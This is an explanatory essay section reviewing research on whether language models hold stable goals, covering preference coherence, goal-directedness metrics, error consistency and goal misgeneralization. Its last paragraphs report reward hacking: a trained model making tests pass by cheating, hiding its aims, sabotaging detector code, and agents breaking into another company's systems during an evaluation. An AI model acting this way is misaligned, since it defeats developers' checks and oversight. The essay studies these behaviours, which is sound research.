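Coherence didn't rise steadily with size either. The table shows the pass rates of three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning helped all three, but this isn't universal. Another model, GLM-4.5, fell from 80% to 71%.

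The pass rate is a poor guide to which model is the most coherent, because one small dip among seven versions is enough to fail, while a model that rejects all seven every time passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its choices also changed unusually little from one version to the next. The test is better evidence that models have many circular preferences among closely related options. Mazeika and colleagues would rarely have found these by sampling from 500 very different outcomes. A language model may have a rough ranking of outcomes that is unreliable for closely related options.

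### Do the preferences affect behaviour?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60% of the time. These answers are still only stated preferences, and a goal should also affect what a model does when getting what it prefers depends on its work.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven language models. They first measured each model's preferences, and the fitted scores correctly predicted about 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries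 without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version's entry won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51% |
| A strong request for effort, against none | 77% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61% |
| A harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 41% |

The models could do better work when asked, and the prospect of a harmful outcome made their work worse, so they weren't ignoring the sponsor. But the outcomes they ranked highest didn't detectably motivate them more than low-ranked ones. This may be partly because many low-ranked outcomes were still good, such as saving the lives of people of a less favoured nationality, but that can't fully explain the result, because promising a preferred outcome also didn't improve the work compared with promising nothing.

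This is evidence against the stronger version of the as-if claim, that a language model behaves as if it were maximising one set of scores across everything it does. The model's stated preferences may be stable in the setting where it states them without being goals.

Models do pursue goals that users give them, though not always fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

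(actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing at random gives 15 cm on average, the model could reach 18 cm if it used all its abilities, and it builds 17.4 cm. Its goal-directedness is its gain over random choice divided by the gain it could have made, which is 2.4/3, or 0.8. A model with weak abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully, so the measure separates how fully a model uses its abilities from how strong they are.

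To estimate what each model could achieve, the researchers tested the necessary skills separately. In the tower task, models had to measure the blocks with an unreliable ruler, so more measurements gave a better estimate. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. As a result, most chose worse blocks than they could have. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped, but it still did worse than it could have.

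The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests a fairly stable tendency to pursue whatever goal the prompt sets. That differs from having a stable goal of their own. A shortfall could even come from a competing goal, such as a trained tendency to finish quickly, which the test didn't measure. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, mostly on models from 2024, and left out reasoning models, so the scores are weak evidence about today's strongest systems.

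*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for a language model agent. The agent coped with changes to its surroundings that left the task equally hard, and with tasks that required intermediate goals. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour, and a system with a firmly fixed goal should be able to ignore them.

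### Consistent and inconsistent failures

If a model pursued the wrong goal, one would expect many of its failures to point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent failures are by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A system that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A system that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have the same total error, but only the first makes the same error every time. The researchers call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*, so it is 0% for the first system and 100% for the second.

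The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Models reason longer partly because some questions are harder, but the pattern also appeared between longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

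Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate the steps of an optimiser minimising a function. As network size increased, variance came to dominate the remaining error. Apparently, a network can learn what to optimise faster than it learns to optimise it reliably.

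Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results weaken the case for expecting a stable goal behind every failure, but they don't rule out such goals. If squared bias falls from 5 to 1 and variance falls from 5 to 3, error-incoherence (variance's share of the error) rises from 50% to 75%, even though both kinds of error have fallen. Varied actions can also serve a constant goal, as when a burglar tries a different window every night. And a consistent error on a science question may come from a false belief rather than a goal.

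Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging several attempts reduces variance. Averaging does not reduce bias, however, so it will not correct a system that reliably pursues the wrong thing.

### Unintended goals

An early example of such a system came from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, skilfully avoiding obstacles on the way. As in the imagined maze with red doors, two goals fitted the training equally well, since running right and collecting the coin had always earned the same reward. Placing the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

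The CoinRun agent behaved as though it wanted to reach the end of the level, which supports an as-if description but is weak evidence about inner search. An agent that represents the end of the level as a goal could behave the same way as one that has only a habit of moving right while dodging obstacles. The experiment showed only that the behaviour was stable across new levels.

In CoinRun, the reward matched what the developers wanted, but the agent learned something else. Hubinger and colleagues call this a failure of *inner* alignment if the agent is an internal optimiser. *Outer* alignment fails when the reward itself differs from what the developers want. For example, a programming agent may earn full marks by making the tests report success without solving the problem, which developers call reward hacking.

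In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a language model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as hiding its aims and cooperating with malicious users. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

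Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations that resembled that training, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model in the prompt during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model still cheated, but it mostly didn't develop the wider misbehaviour.

The process claim holds here, because training raised the reward. The model's behaviour afterwards is harder to describe as maximising anything. Sabotaging a cheating detector might protect future rewards, but cooperating with malicious users wouldn't obviously earn any. A change in the training prompt prevented most of this behaviour, so the model may have learned what sort of character cheats and then behaved like that character elsewhere. That would be a broad disposition, which could be dangerous without being a single stable goal. The experiment didn't test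 whether the model searched internally for ways to achieve a goal.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. This behaviour also fits an as-if description, but agents might investigate scoring because they represent a high score as a goal, or because similar investigations had often come before a reward in training.
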